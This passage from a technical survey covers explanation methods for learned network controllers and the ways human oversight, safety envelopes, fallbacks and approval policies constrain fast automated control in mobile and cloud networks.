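Trees have been most useful for exposing models that learned the wrong thing. Gupta's *Making the Self-Driving “Net” Work* describes a model that detects attempts to guess passwords on websites and scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. An analysis with Trustee showed that the model had learned a shortcut, a pattern that separates the examples in one dataset but has little to do with the task.

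For example, if all the attacks in a dataset come from one laboratory machine, a model can learn to identify attacks by the length of that machine's route to the server. It then scores almost perfectly on other data from the same laboratory but fails when an attack comes from elsewhere. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this, but an engineer who saw route length at the top of a decision tree would be suspicious at once.

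Trustee's developers found such flaws in several published models for network security and traced most of them to public datasets. These models classify traffic rather than control it, so the finding doesn't show how common shortcuts are in learned controllers. It is still the best evidence here that an explanation can reveal a serious fault in a model with a high test score.

### Explanations in words

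Large trees are hard to interpret partly because they use the controller's raw inputs. Agua instead uses concepts a network engineer might use, such as "rapidly increasing latency". A language model proposes the concepts from a survey of the field, and engineers edit the list. The final list for congestion control had eight concepts.

The language model then describes recorded inputs in words, and software scores how closely each description matches each concept. A small neural network learns to predict these scores from the controller's internal values. A final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results to reproduce the controller's choice. The largest weighted scores form the explanation, and producing it no longer requires the language model.

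In the Gelato example, an engineer might wonder why the controller chose a low quality even though the viewer's store of video was recovering. In Agua's explanation, the main factor was "extreme network degradation". The recorded inputs supported this, since the time to deliver two seconds of video had risen from 1 second to 3 before falling to 2.

| Controller or model | Fidelity of Trustee's full tree | Fidelity of Agua |
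|---|---|---|
| Gelato, video quality | 0.946 | 0.983 |
| Aurora, congestion control | 0.215 | 0.936 |
| Detector of denial-of-service attacks | 0.991 | 1.000 |

Agua does better in the comparison partly because it has access to the controller's internal values, while Trustee works only from inputs and outputs. Fidelity also doesn't show that the concepts are named correctly. If the language model described some inputs badly, Agua could reproduce a decision correctly but attribute it to the wrong concept. Engineers therefore need to check the explanation against the measurements, as Patel and colleagues did for Gelato.

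Aurora's individual decisions come too quickly to make much sense one at a time, so Patel and colleagues averaged Agua's explanations over longer intervals. The averages help an engineer understand a period of unstable throughput, but they can hide the single decision that started it.

### Explanations from past behaviour

Another approach describes the policy's past behaviour in simple symbols. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) converts each measurement into its direction of change and the quarter of its usual range that it falls in. A sharp rise in the number of users becomes "increase, top quarter". The software then counts how often the policy takes each kind of action, and records what the policy does next and how the measurements respond.

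They used this to compare two versions of a policy that divides radio capacity among classes of customers. One version's reward favoured high throughput, and the other's favoured short queues for customers who need low delay. The second version kept those queues only slightly shorter. This suggested that changing the reward's weights was not enough, which is useful to know before approving the policy.

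The software can also use the same records to change the policy's actions. When the policy chooses an action, the software looks up what the policy did in similar situations and substitutes the action that earned the highest reward. Over ten test episodes on recorded radio measurements, this raised the median total reward of a scheduling policy by about 12 percent. A similar attempt with Metis gained less than 0.1 percent.

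The gain shows that the records contain useful information, but it is weak evidence that the explanations help people, because the substitution works without anyone reading them. A test with an operator's restriction is closer to practical use. It barred the policy from serving one user for about 500 steps. Deleting that user from the policy's choices reduced the reward, while substituting past actions that had left the user out increased it.

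Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, extended the method to policies that use forecasts and found two design faults. One was in the reward for a policy that schedules groups of phones. The reward's fairness term used all the data delivered since the start, so as the totals grew, a single decision hardly affected it. The policy then optimized for short-term throughput by serving groups that interfered with each other.

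The other fault was in a video controller's inputs. Its bandwidth input contained three past values, the current one and four forecasts, while its throughput input contained seven past values and the current one. The policy had learned to rely on certain positions in the bandwidth list and relied on the same positions in the throughput list, where they represented different times. Before a redesign, the controller's average bitrate was 1.8 percent higher than that of a version without forecasts, and afterwards it was 9 percent higher. The redesign also added forecasts and changed the forecasting model, so correcting the positions may account for only part of the gain.

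### The speed of a single explanation

SIA takes 0.65 milliseconds on average to explain one decision. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, took 141 and 159 milliseconds on the same task. For a cell that makes 1,000 decisions a second, SHAP would need 141 seconds to explain each second of operation, while SIA would need 0.65 seconds. SIA's speed makes it practical to store an explanation with every decision, but 0.65 milliseconds is 65 times as long as a 10-microsecond budget for link adaptation.

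SIA is fast because it reuses counts of past actions. Suppose the policy cut its rate in 90 percent of past cases with low throughput but only 30 percent of cases with a medium queue, an average of 60 percent. SIA measures how far each percentage is from the average, and reduces the score of any measurement that usually went with a different action. If the policy now cuts its rate, SIA attributes the cut mostly to low throughput.

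SHAP and LIME instead change the inputs and observe how the policy's output changes. This is slower, but it tests the policy directly. If low throughput and long delay nearly always occur together, SIA's counts can give both a high score even if the policy ignores one of them. Changing one input at a time could show which of them the policy uses, though it may create combinations that never occur on a real network.

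### Explaining conflicts between xApps

An explanation of one policy doesn't show how it will interact with another. In *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference*, Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2025) try to identify settings that affect the same performance measure, since two xApps that control such settings may conflict.

One method first trains a model to predict performance from the settings, then uses SHAP to estimate how much each setting contributes to the predictions. Next, it draws a graph with arrows from the most influential settings to the performance measures. Finally, it estimates the average change in performance when one setting changes by one unit.

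This last step has to account for settings that affect each other. For example, a cell with more bandwidth can use more blocks of spectrum, so comparing cells that use many blocks with cells that use few would partly measure the effect of bandwidth. Comparing cells with equal bandwidth avoids this.

In a simulation with one base station and one phone, each extra decibel of transmit power raised spectral efficiency by 0.0025 on average, and each extra megahertz of bandwidth lowered it by 0.0032. An operator could estimate from these averages that about 1.3 decibels of extra power would offset the loss from one extra megahertz. But the effects varied with network conditions, so the averages could mislead in a particular case.

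The SHAP analysis also showed that bandwidth had almost no influence on throughput, which Sharma and colleagues call counterintuitive. They suggest that transmit power, which ranged from 1 to 40 dBm (a factor of about 8,000), masked the effect of bandwidth. Another reason may be that the phone was simulating a video call, and more bandwidth can't increase a call's throughput once it has enough capacity.

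The graph therefore had no arrow from bandwidth to throughput, and the later steps never tested for one. On a crowded cell, an operator who relied on this graph could miss an obvious conflict. The explanation accurately described a model of the simulated data, but those data didn't represent a busy network. Live data would add another problem, because xApps choose their settings in response to conditions that the records may not include.

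### Orca's fairness

People can also explain a controller by reasoning from its design. According to Mazilu and colleagues, Orca's designers argued that it shares links fairly because its reward includes "power", which rises with throughput and falls with delay, and because it includes the classic TCP pattern of fixed increases and proportional cuts.

The argument about increases and cuts is sound for simple senders. Suppose two senders use 80 and 20 megabits per second on a 100-megabit link. Both halve their rates, to 40 and 10, and then each adds 25, which brings them to 65 and 35. The gap shrinks from 60 to 30, and the next cycle reduces it to 15.

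But in Orca, the neural policy then rescales each sender's limit, and the designers' argument does not rule out rescaling that undoes almost all the progress towards equal shares. For example, if the policy multiplied the faster sender's 65 by 1.2 and the slower sender's 35 by 0.6, the rates would be 78 and 21.

In tests by Mazilu and colleagues, two Orca senders with equal delays shared a 100-megabit link. When the buffer held one bandwidth-delay product, the slower sender consistently got less than half the throughput of the faster one, and Cubic was much fairer. Orca shared the link more fairly with smaller and larger buffers, but it was fairer than Cubic only with the large buffer, and only at some delays.

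The tests don't show why Orca was unfair, so the multiplication example describes only a possible cause. They do show that the designers' explanation was incomplete. It described real parts of the design but didn't establish that they determined how senders shared a link. Orca's original evaluation of how it shares with ordinary TCP traffic used only one bandwidth-delay product, so it was unlikely to reveal where the explanation stops holding. A better check would be to use the explanation to predict how fairness should change with buffer size, then test that prediction.

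### Replacing the neural policy with readable rules

If engineers replace the neural policy with a readable one, they can read the rule that actually runs, so safety no longer depends on how faithfully an explanation matches the policy. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents DeRAN, a system that makes this replacement for two kinds of xApp.

Engineers define a few concepts, such as the load on a neighbouring cell, and specify which measurements each may use. Small neural networks turn those measurements into scores from 0 to 1. The software then searches for a formula or a set of rules that uses the scores to imitate another neural network, called the teacher. A safety layer corrects actions that break fixed limits. It also replaces actions it estimates to be risky with ones that worked before in similar conditions.

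One set of rules for moving a phone to another cell reads as follows:

1. Move the phone if the new cell's signal score is more than 0.12 higher than the current cell's and the new cell's load score is below 0.47.
2. Otherwise, move it if the current signal score is below 0.32 and the new one is above 0.58.
3. Otherwise, move it if the score for poor service is above 0.50, the new signal score is above 0.63 and the new load score is below 0.42.
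4. Otherwise, stay.

An engineer can find a possible fault just by reading these rules. Suppose both cells have a signal score of 0.7 and a load score of 0.4, and service is poor for some other reason, with a score of 0.6. Rule 3 moves the phone to the other cell. If service stays poor, the rule moves the phone back at the next decision, half a second later, and keeps switching it between the two cells. Lu and colleagues did see phones bounce between cells under extreme load when they removed the part of the safety layer that substitutes past actions.

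The tests of DeRAN used an indoor 5G network with 14 phones. Each method ran five times, for 10,000 decisions (about 83 minutes) per run. The table shows the results for dividing radio capacity among three classes of customers. "Size" is the number of symbols in the formulas, or the corresponding measure for a neural network.

| Controller | Reward, % of teacher's | Throughput target missed, % | Delay target missed, % | Size |
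|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher | 100 | 7.4 | 1.5 | Not given |
| DeRAN | 78.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 56 |
| DeRAN without the safety layer | 62.2 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 56 |
| Neural network using DeRAN's concepts | 86.8 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3,217 |

DeRAN lost more than a fifth of the reward but missed its targets less often than the teacher. The reward also counts efficient use of spectrum, so an operator might accept the loss in return for more reliable service. DeRAN missed few targets because it had a safety layer, which the teacher lacked. A neural policy with the same safety layer might do better still.

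The last row helps to separate the loss due to readability from other losses. Replacing the formulas with a neural network raised the reward from 78.2 to 86.8 percent, so the readable form lowered it by about 9 percentage points. Readability did not lower the reward for moving phones between cells, where the rules reached 87.1 percent of the teacher's reward and a neural network using the same concepts reached 86.8 percent.

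Other readable students did worse on the capacity task. SymbXRL's best average reward per decision was 0.65 with 206 symbols, and Metis reached 0.43 with 532, compared with 0.71 for DeRAN. These results support using readable rules for yes-or-no decisions that an xApp makes every half second. They provide little evidence about link adaptation, where DeRAN's median computing time of about 95 microseconds on the capacity task would already be too long.

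DeRAN is also less transparent than its rules make it look. A load score of 0.47 is the output of a small neural network and doesn't mean that the cell is 47 percent full. Lu and colleagues checked that each score moved in the expected direction when suitable measurements changed, but an engineer would also have to test what load a score of 0.47 corresponds to. The risk estimate in the safety layer comes from another neural network.

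Operators can instead keep the neural policy and add readable corrections, like those in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. This preserves more of the policy's performance, but decisions that no correction covers remain opaque.

### When the policy keeps learning

Like a test or a proof, an explanation applies only to the version of the policy that engineers analysed. According to Jabbari and colleagues, Metis takes about 30 minutes to retrain a tree. A policy that updates every 1.6 seconds, as OnRL's did, would change about 1,125 times in that period. The tree might still describe the policy's general behaviour, but engineers would need to check the tree's fidelity again to find out.

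SIA updates its counts continually, but old counts can outweigh new behaviour. Suppose a policy has cut its rate all 10,000 times it met a certain situation, and an update then makes it hold the rate instead. After it has held the rate 100 times, the counts still show cuts in 99 percent of cases. Discarding old counts would help, but the explanation would then rest on less data.

To reconstruct past decisions, engineers could save every version of the policy. A policy with 3,500 parameters takes about 14 kilobytes, so updates every 1.6 seconds would produce 54,000 versions and 756 megabytes a day. Storing that much is affordable for one policy but would be expensive for thousands of base stations. Engineers might instead be able to recreate a version later from saved training data and random choices, if the software repeats the calculations exactly.

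DeRAN's design allows the teacher to keep learning while only the readable student controls the network. Engineers could then review each new set of rules before installing it, or have software reject any set that breaks a fixed requirement. But retraining can also change the neural networks that compute the scores used in the rules. The rule "load score below 0.47" could keep the same wording while its meaning changes, and comparing the old and new rules would not reveal the change. Lu and colleagues froze the students during their tests, so this arrangement is largely untested.

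### Whether explanations help network operators

*A NetAI Manifesto (Part II)* (Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes network operators as "very reluctant" to deploy learned models. It argues that people can judge when a model works, when it fails and why only if they can understand it. Several operators have since deployed learned link adaptation, so the reluctance has eased for at least one function.

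There is little evidence that the explanations described here would help those operators. Duttagupta and colleagues themselves judged how clear SymbXRL's explanations were. Lu and colleagues measured readability by counting symbols, although a short formula can still be hard to understand. Neither group reports a test with working network operators, nor do Jabbari and colleagues or Sharma and colleagues. The design faults that SIA exposed show that explanations can help researchers who know the policy well, but not that they would help an engineer during an outage.

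A useful trial would give operators records from faulty controllers, with explanations for only half of the records, and measure how often and how quickly the operators find the fault. Some of the explanations should be wrong, because Willinger and colleagues warn that people may give an automated system more freedom than its abilities justify, and a plausible but false explanation could encourage this.

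## Human oversight when no person can react in time

Explanations cannot help anyone intervene in a decision that takes a millisecond. Whether people still control such a system depends on when they can influence its decisions.

### Three forms of oversight

People can approve each change the controller proposes before it takes effect, which researchers call keeping a human in the loop. They can also watch while the controller acts by itself, and step in or switch it off if something looks wrong. Or they can set limits in advance and have software enforce them while the controller runs.

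The fastest controllers rule out approval, since a single cell can make 60,000 decisions a minute.

Human monitoring works if there is time to step in. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how power-grid operators work out the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. For example, if an overloaded line will disconnect itself in ten minutes and rerouting the power takes four, the operator has six minutes to decide.

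In a data network, the same calculation can show that a person has no time to react. In the earlier retry example, new requests start to time out about 1.7 seconds after the server loses half its capacity. If an engineer's order to refuse some requests takes two seconds to reach the server, the engineer would have to decide 0.3 seconds before the fault to prevent the overload. An engineer who decides after the fault can only end the overload once it has started.

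One organisation can use different forms of oversight at different speeds. Mussi and colleagues describe automated railway systems that detect delays and reschedule trains without human approval, while supervisors review the results and adjust settings such as which trains get priority. A mobile operator could likewise approve each new version of a policy, check its daily results, and rely on preset limits to constrain its millisecond decisions.

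### The argument that fast learning defeats oversight

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, argues that machine learning needs human oversight because it can fail when its context changes, but that a human in the loop is rarely practical. Speed is a large part of why people use machine learning, so slowing it down to human speed removes much of the benefit. For fast learned controllers in networks, the worry has four premises:

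1. The controller can do harm before a person can respond.
2. Tests before release do not settle how it will behave in service.
3. People find its behaviour hard to diagnose.
4. Its errors can spread.

The conclusion is that people lose effective control of the network unless something else provides that control. The argument is somewhat persuasive because people normally control a machine by testing it beforehand, stepping in while it runs, and finding and fixing faults afterwards. The first three premises each give a reason why one of these methods would work less well, and the fourth gives a reason why failures would be more serious.

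The harm a controller can do in five minutes depends on what it decides. A faulty link-adaptation policy that wastes a tenth of a cell's capacity for that long loses the equivalent of 30 seconds at full capacity, and engineers have nothing to repair after they switch it off. A controller that withdraws routes could cut off thousands of customers in the same time. The first premise is true of both controllers, but it matters much more for the one that withdraws routes.

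The premise about tests is well supported. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that the usual test, accuracy on data held back from training, assumes that conditions in use will match those in training. Searches for worst cases have found large failures even in frozen policies. But inconclusive tests can still be good evidence, especially when they include a large trial of a frozen policy on live traffic. They are much weaker evidence about a policy that has changed since it was tested.

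The claim about diagnosis is only partly right. A neural policy is hard to read, but the conventional faults behind the AWS and Cloudflare outages were also slow to find. Engineers can restore service without understanding a policy if they suspect it and can switch it off. A learned controller makes the search harder mainly because engineers can't rule it out as the cause by reading its code.

Errors certainly spread in ordinary automation, but the evidence that they spread from learned controllers is indirect.

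The argument is strongest for a neural policy that keeps learning and controls something with large consequences, such as routes. It is weak for a frozen policy that picks encodings, and most learned control that mobile operators have deployed at millisecond speeds seems to be of that kind.

### TCP has always outrun people

For decades, computers have controlled networks faster than people can react. A TCP sender may change its rate many times a second, and automatic failover moves traffic off a broken link before an engineer has read the alarm. People kept control of the internet even though such automation was in use long before anyone trained a neural network to run part of it, so speed alone does not remove human control.

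The usual reply is that these older rules are fixed and readable. An engineer can tell from Cubic's rule that random packet loss will slow it down, and the rule will be the same next month. People exercised control when they wrote the rule and agreed to use it.

This reply is sound, but its scope is narrower than it seems. People could read the ARPANET's routing rule, but routes still oscillated under heavy traffic for years. AWS's engineers could read the failover rule that removed working capacity in October 2025. In tests with distorted measurements, Chen and colleagues found that the hand-designed controllers BBR and Vegas lost more of their performance than one of the two learned controllers did. Readability did not prevent any of these failures, though it did help the ARPANET's engineers with the repair.

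Some learned controllers also have fixed or readable rules.

| Controller | Can people read the rule? | Does the tested rule stay in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | Yes | Yes |
| Vivace | Yes | Yes, although it keeps searching for a better rate |
| DeRAN with frozen rules | Mostly | Yes, until engineers replace it |
| Frozen neural policy | No | Yes, until the next update |
| OnRL and ACC | No | No |

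The reply therefore fully distinguishes TCP only from the controllers in the last row. A frozen neural policy is as fixed as Cubic between updates, but engineers know how it behaves only from tests. Cubic has also been used for many years on a huge variety of networks. A new hand-written rule would lack that record too, so part of the trust in TCP comes from experience rather than from how engineers wrote it.

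### People make poor monitors

Having a person watch a screen doesn't solve the problem, even when there is time to act. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes. False alarms make this worse, because if only one in 50 alarms is real, an engineer who ignores them all is right 98 percent of the time.

Supervisors of a controller that fails once a year also get almost no practice at taking over. Mussi and colleagues argue that as systems automate more of the thinking, their designers must deliberately preserve human skills. Otherwise, the person who has to step in may know the network less well than operators did twenty years ago.

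Slow manual control can fail too. Belter and Głąbowski (2026) write in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* that management by human experts worked while networks changed little, but is increasingly inadequate for networks with many kinds of equipment and services. People also make mistakes. Cloudflare had good reason to replace risky manual changes, even though its automated clean-up task went badly.

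### Safety envelopes

Manheim proposes instead that people set limits and machines enforce them. A safety envelope is the range within which a controller may act freely. Manheim describes three kinds of envelope, which differ in how much people have to know about the system.

A provable envelope guarantees safety, but people can build one only if they fully understand how the system behaves. Manheim's example is a set of rules for self-driving cars that require each car to keep enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes as hard as physically possible. If all cars obey the rules, they provably never collide, whatever policy each one otherwise follows.

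A network can also have a provable envelope. If 20 senders share a 100-megabit-per-second link and software caps each at 5 megabits per second, they cannot overload the link, whatever their policies do. But the cap leaves 95 percent of the link idle when only one sender has data to send.

Financial markets use circuit breakers to limit how far a price may move, whatever the cause. A cap on how many routes a program may withdraw likewise works without anyone understanding why the program is withdrawing them. The cap can stop a catastrophe, but it does not rule out smaller harms that stay under the limit.

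Manheim proposes a dynamic safety envelope as a compromise. Software watches for changes in the system, and people adjust the limits at their own speed, without reviewing individual decisions. On the shared link, they could raise the cap to 25 megabits per second when only four senders are active. But if the other 16 came back before anyone lowered it, the 20 senders could offer five times what the link can carry. It would be safer to let software tighten the limits at once and require a person to loosen them.

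Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea a stopgap. Some recent designs for mobile networks come close. In *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026), a slow agent built on a language model makes plans, and a faster controller carries them out. If the language model fails to respond, the controller continues with the last plan that passed its checks. The agent can also test plans on a digital twin. If the twin's predictions drift too far from live measurements, the agent takes smaller steps, stops relying on the twin and tightens its own limits.

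### Limits on actions

The simplest machine-enforced limit is a bound on each action, such as OnRL's maximum bitrate or a base station's licensed transmit power. Checking the bound takes a single comparison, so it can meet even a deadline of a few microseconds.

Bounds on single values are not enough when several values have to fit together. Software can then use projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one:

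*a*′ = the permitted action that minimises ‖*a*′ − *a*‖²

Here *a* is the action the policy proposes, *a*′ is the one the network carries out, and the double bars denote the distance between them. Suppose a cell has 50 blocks of spectrum, and a policy proposes 30, 20 and 10 for three classes of customers, 60 in total. With no other rule, projection takes 3.3 blocks from each class. If the operator has promised the third class at least 8 blocks, that class gets 8 and the other two lose 4 each, which leaves 26, 16 and 8. Software would then round any fractions to whole blocks.

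The nearest permitted action isn't necessarily a good one. If the first class is idle and the second is overloaded, taking 4 blocks from each is a poor choice, although it breaks no rule. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the proposed action from the executed one. Engineers should record both, because a policy that keeps proposing forbidden actions will look safe if they record only the executed ones.

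*xTRUCE* (2026) applies such limits to xApps run by language models, which may propose nonsensical actions. Every action must obey the equipment's physical limits and the operator's rules, but the xApps' performance targets are relaxed if they can't all be met at once. Finding a good compromise can take too long, so the software always keeps a verified action ready. On a testbed with real radio transmissions, it produced a safe action in every 100-millisecond interval, even when the main calculation overran.

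Engineers can also limit how fast a controller changes settings. The limit has to apply per unit of time, not only per decision. A controller that may raise a setting by 5 percent per decision can double it in 15 decisions. That takes 0.75 seconds if the controller makes one decision per 50-millisecond round trip, but 15 milliseconds if it makes one every millisecond.

A related limit is a minimum time between changes, which *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) derives from the delay in the control loop. Its agents act every 5 seconds, observing the network takes about 1 second, and delivering a new setting takes a median of 0.26 seconds. The researchers estimate the total delay at about 7 seconds and set the minimum interval to 8, so that an agent sees the effect of one change before another is made. Their software will not start a test if the interval is shorter than the estimated delay. This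 addresses the oscillation that arises when controllers react to old measurements, but 8 seconds is a long time to wait in an emergency.

All these limits are applied outside the policy, unlike those that *Canopy* builds into training. They therefore hold at every step, but they sometimes override a better choice.

### Switching to a fallback

A permitted action can still be the wrong one, so many designs add a fallback, a simpler controller that takes over when the learned one looks unsafe. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, called Simplex, in which a monitor switches between a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts and a simple, safe one. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that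 the purpose is to restrict what the learned controller may do rather than verify all of it.

Al-Eryani notes in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) that engineers verify only the fallback and the switch, and that a slow switch and an alarm tuned to avoid false triggers both use up the same safety margin. Suppose a queue must stay below 100 packets and can grow by 2 packets per millisecond. If the fallback needs 10 milliseconds to take effect, the monitor has to trigger at 80 packets. If the monitor may also undercount the queue by 5 packets, it has to trigger at 75. If detection takes 2 seconds, the queue could grow by 4,000 packets before the monitor triggers, so no threshold would be low enough.

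The quickest fallbacks respond to late answers. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026) describes a platform that runs programs inside a base station, where some tasks have deadlines measured in microseconds. For one class of programs, the platform checks the deadline at three points and skips, discards or reverses any late result, so the radio never uses it. If a graphics processor slows down, the station loses at most the current time slot. After repeated or serious faults, a circuit breaker can shut the program out. In one test, a receiver with a limit of 150 microseconds took a median of 82 microseconds, and 112 or less in 99.9 percent of runs.

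These safeguards act fast enough for a base station, but they catch only late answers and program crashes, so they don't detect when a policy picks the wrong encoding on time.

### Falling back on unfamiliar input

Catching decisions that arrive on time but are wrong requires some sign that the policy is facing conditions it can't handle well. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested three such signs on Pensieve, the video-streaming policy, with a simple rule based on stored video as the fallback.

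The first sign was unfamiliar input, which a detector identified by comparing the average and spread of recent throughput with those in training. If it flagged three decisions in a row as unfamiliar, the simple rule took over. The other two signs were based on how much the outputs of five versions of a neural network differed when each was trained from a different random starting point. One sign used networks that chose actions, and the other used networks that predicted future reward.

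The researchers used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks and four artificial. When training and test conditions matched, Pensieve beat the simple rule every time. The protected versions also beat the simple rule but did worse than Pensieve because their safeguards sometimes triggered unnecessarily. In the 30 mismatched combinations, Pensieve was usually worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

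All three safeguards improved Pensieve's average, median and worst results in those 30 combinations. Detecting unfamiliar input had the best average and worst-case results, while disagreement about future reward had the highest single result. Disagreement about actions had a lower average than random choice. The researchers suspect this is because separately trained policies can be equally good and still choose different actions, which makes such disagreement a poor sign of trouble.

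These safeguards would be hard to use in a faster loop. The quickest took about 0.5 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for a video player that decides every few seconds but 50 times a 10-microsecond limit for link adaptation. A later approach, in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, uses short rules learned from known failures to decide when to correct the policy.

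### Stopping the learning or stopping the control

A controller that keeps learning while it runs needs separate switches for learning and for control. Microsoft researchers built this separation into a system for cloud servers, described in *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022). They estimated that 35 percent of the 77 programs that manage processor speed, memory and other resources on Azure servers could benefit from learning on the server itself. Engineers cannot fully test such models beforehand because each one learns from custom-specific work that nobody has seen yet.

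SOL runs two loops. One collects data, rejects impossible readings, updates the model and makes predictions. The other acts at regular intervals, whether or not it has a prediction. Each prediction has an expiry time, so a delayed program cannot act on an old one. If the model's accuracy drops too low, SOL replaces its predictions with a safe default while the model keeps learning, so its accuracy may recover.

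The acting loop also checks the results independently and stops if customers' work suffers. Each program has a clean-up function that returns the server to a safe state. Engineers can call this function at any time without knowing how the program works, so it remains useful even if the model is opaque.

The researchers deliberately caused faults on a single server. The first three rows of the table cover a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose processor speeds, and the last row covers a program that moves data between fast and slow memory.

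| Fault | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model always picks the top speed, for work that gains nothing from it | Power up 268% | Power up 18% |
| 5% of readings are invalid | Performance down 17% | No loss |
| Prediction arrives 30 seconds late | Power up 36% | Power up 3% |
| Work changes too abruptly to learn | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

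In the memory test, a safeguard that checked only results took several minutes to correct a run of bad predictions. Checking the model's accuracy as well kept those predictions from having any effect. Wang and colleagues call poor results a lagging indicator, because customers may already have noticed a problem by the time they appear.

SOL can take control away from a model while it keeps learning. Sometimes it is better to leave the model in control and pause its learning. Manheim gives the example of software that bans propaganda accounts and learns from live data. An opponent could feed it misleading messages until it bans innocent users. If the software detects a sudden change in the data, it could exclude the new data from its training until a person has reviewed them.

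During a network outage, engineers could freeze a policy that still works well and leave it in control. If the policy has already learned something harmful, freezing would preserve it, so they need to restore a saved version or use the fallback instead.

### How safeguards fail

A safeguard can trigger too late or without good reason, and reducing one error usually increases the other. To avoid reacting to noise, Rotman and colleagues required three warnings in a row before the simple rule takes over. With video in pieces of about four seconds, a viewer could watch roughly 12 seconds at a badly chosen quality before the switch.

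The same setting has very different effects at other speeds. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5 percent of normal decisions, independently of each other. Three false warnings in a row would occur about once in 8,400 decisions, which is once in nine hours for a video player but once in eight seconds for a controller that decides every millisecond. Requiring six in a row reduces the controller's rate to about once in 19 hours and adds only 3 milliseconds of delay. In practice, successive measurements resemble each other, so false warnings come in clusters and unnecessary switches would be more frequent.

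A false trigger does little harm if the fallback is nearly as good as the policy, but Cubic would be a poor fallback on a path with random losses. Frequent switching can also affect a policy that is still learning, as happened with OnRL's safeguard.

The third danger is that many controllers switch to their fallbacks at once. Suppose 100 senders share a link that carries 1,000 megabits per second, and each uses 10. A cable break moves their traffic to a longer route with the same capacity, and every detector registers an unfamiliar delay at the same moment. Each sender switches to a fallback that starts at 12 megabits per second. One sender's extra 2 megabits would be harmless, but 100 senders add 200 and overload the link by a fifth. If they all return to their learned policies when the delay looks normal again, the load may swing back and forth.

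Engineers could make each sender wait a random time before it switches back to the fallback. They could also cap how many may switch at once, but the rest would stay under policies that the detectors have just flagged as unreliable. Testing the fallback with every sender using it at once is better.

This danger is inferred from ordinary automation, such as AWS's failover. SOL's tests could not have revealed it because they ran on one server and treated servers as independent, which is reasonable for processor speeds but not for senders on a shared link. Belter and Głąbowski found in their review that network research still lacks a general way to check, during operation, whether different control loops are making compatible decisions. They also list the time such checks take as an open problem.

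### What operators let AI decide

Operators in 2026 often discuss human approval, but mostly for systems much slower than those above. Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reported in October that the company wants its networks to become increasingly autonomous but will keep human approval for critical changes. TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* adds that the company's AI agents make most decisions themselves, and a human team reviews what they do. People at the company therefore approve a few actions in advance and supervise the rest.

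In Deutsche Telekom's *How much should an AI agent be allowed to decide* (2026), Sven Giesselbach similarly says that companies using AI agents in business software need to build in human approval, access rights and traceability from the start, because they cannot add control as an afterthought.

RAN Guardian, the best-known of Deutsche Telekom's network agents, monitors the mobile network and helps with troubleshooting, according to the company's announcement by Geelen. TelecomLead reports that it can also make corrections, such as moving resources, and that it has cut some tasks from an hour to minutes. The company is extending it to its other European networks, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia, and a second system, MINDR, applies the same approach to the transport and core networks (TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR*).

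An agent that works for minutes leaves time for someone to approve its proposal, but there may be too many proposals for people to check them all. AT&T's AI makes about 700,000 changes a day. If each took a person one minute to check, the company would need almost 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts. If only one change in 1,000 were critical, two people could check all the critical ones.

Selective approval is therefore practical, but it depends on recognising which changes are critical. Cloudflare's clean-up task looked like routine maintenance, so a rule based on a change's size would be safer than one based on its intended purpose.

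Other operators are cautious too. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) describes an industry asking how much freedom it can safely give an agent if it cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. At an industry conference in June, Amazon's cloud business warned that operators still need better software deployment and AI governance before their networks can be fully autonomous, according to Fierce Network's *Telco automation and autonomy are not the same thing* (2026). Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* also reported, from another event, that automation is uneven and that older systems hold it back.

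None of these approval policies can apply to single link adaptation decisions. The nearest equivalent is to approve each new version of the learned policy before it goes into base stations. Bista recommends a similar division, with automatic guards next to the fast loop, learning in slower layers, and human approval for high-impact changes. If a learned policy updates itself every few seconds, engineers can approve only the learning method and the limits around it.

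## What an assessment of robustness should cover

Approving a policy, or a method that keeps producing new policies, requires evidence of how it will behave in service. An assessment can gather this evidence through a series of questions, each with its own test. Engineers should decide in advance which results would stop deployment, because people are tempted to relax a limit when an expensive system narrowly misses it.

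A hypothetical xApp sets the transmit power of 1,000 cells. Once a second, it chooses a power between 10 and 40 watts for each cell, balancing signal strength against energy use and interference. Every night it trains on the day's measurements, and a new version takes over in the morning. If the xApp fails, every cell switches to a fixed 20 watts.

The table gives a possible assessment. The limits in the last column are examples, and each operator would have to choose its own.

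| Question | Test | What the result shows | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what conditions may it run? | Compare the stated range with training data and live records | Whether training covered real conditions | Over 1% of live hours fall outside the range |
| Are decisions on time? | Full load on the real controller, with other xApps running | The slowest response under that load | A late decision changes a cell's power |
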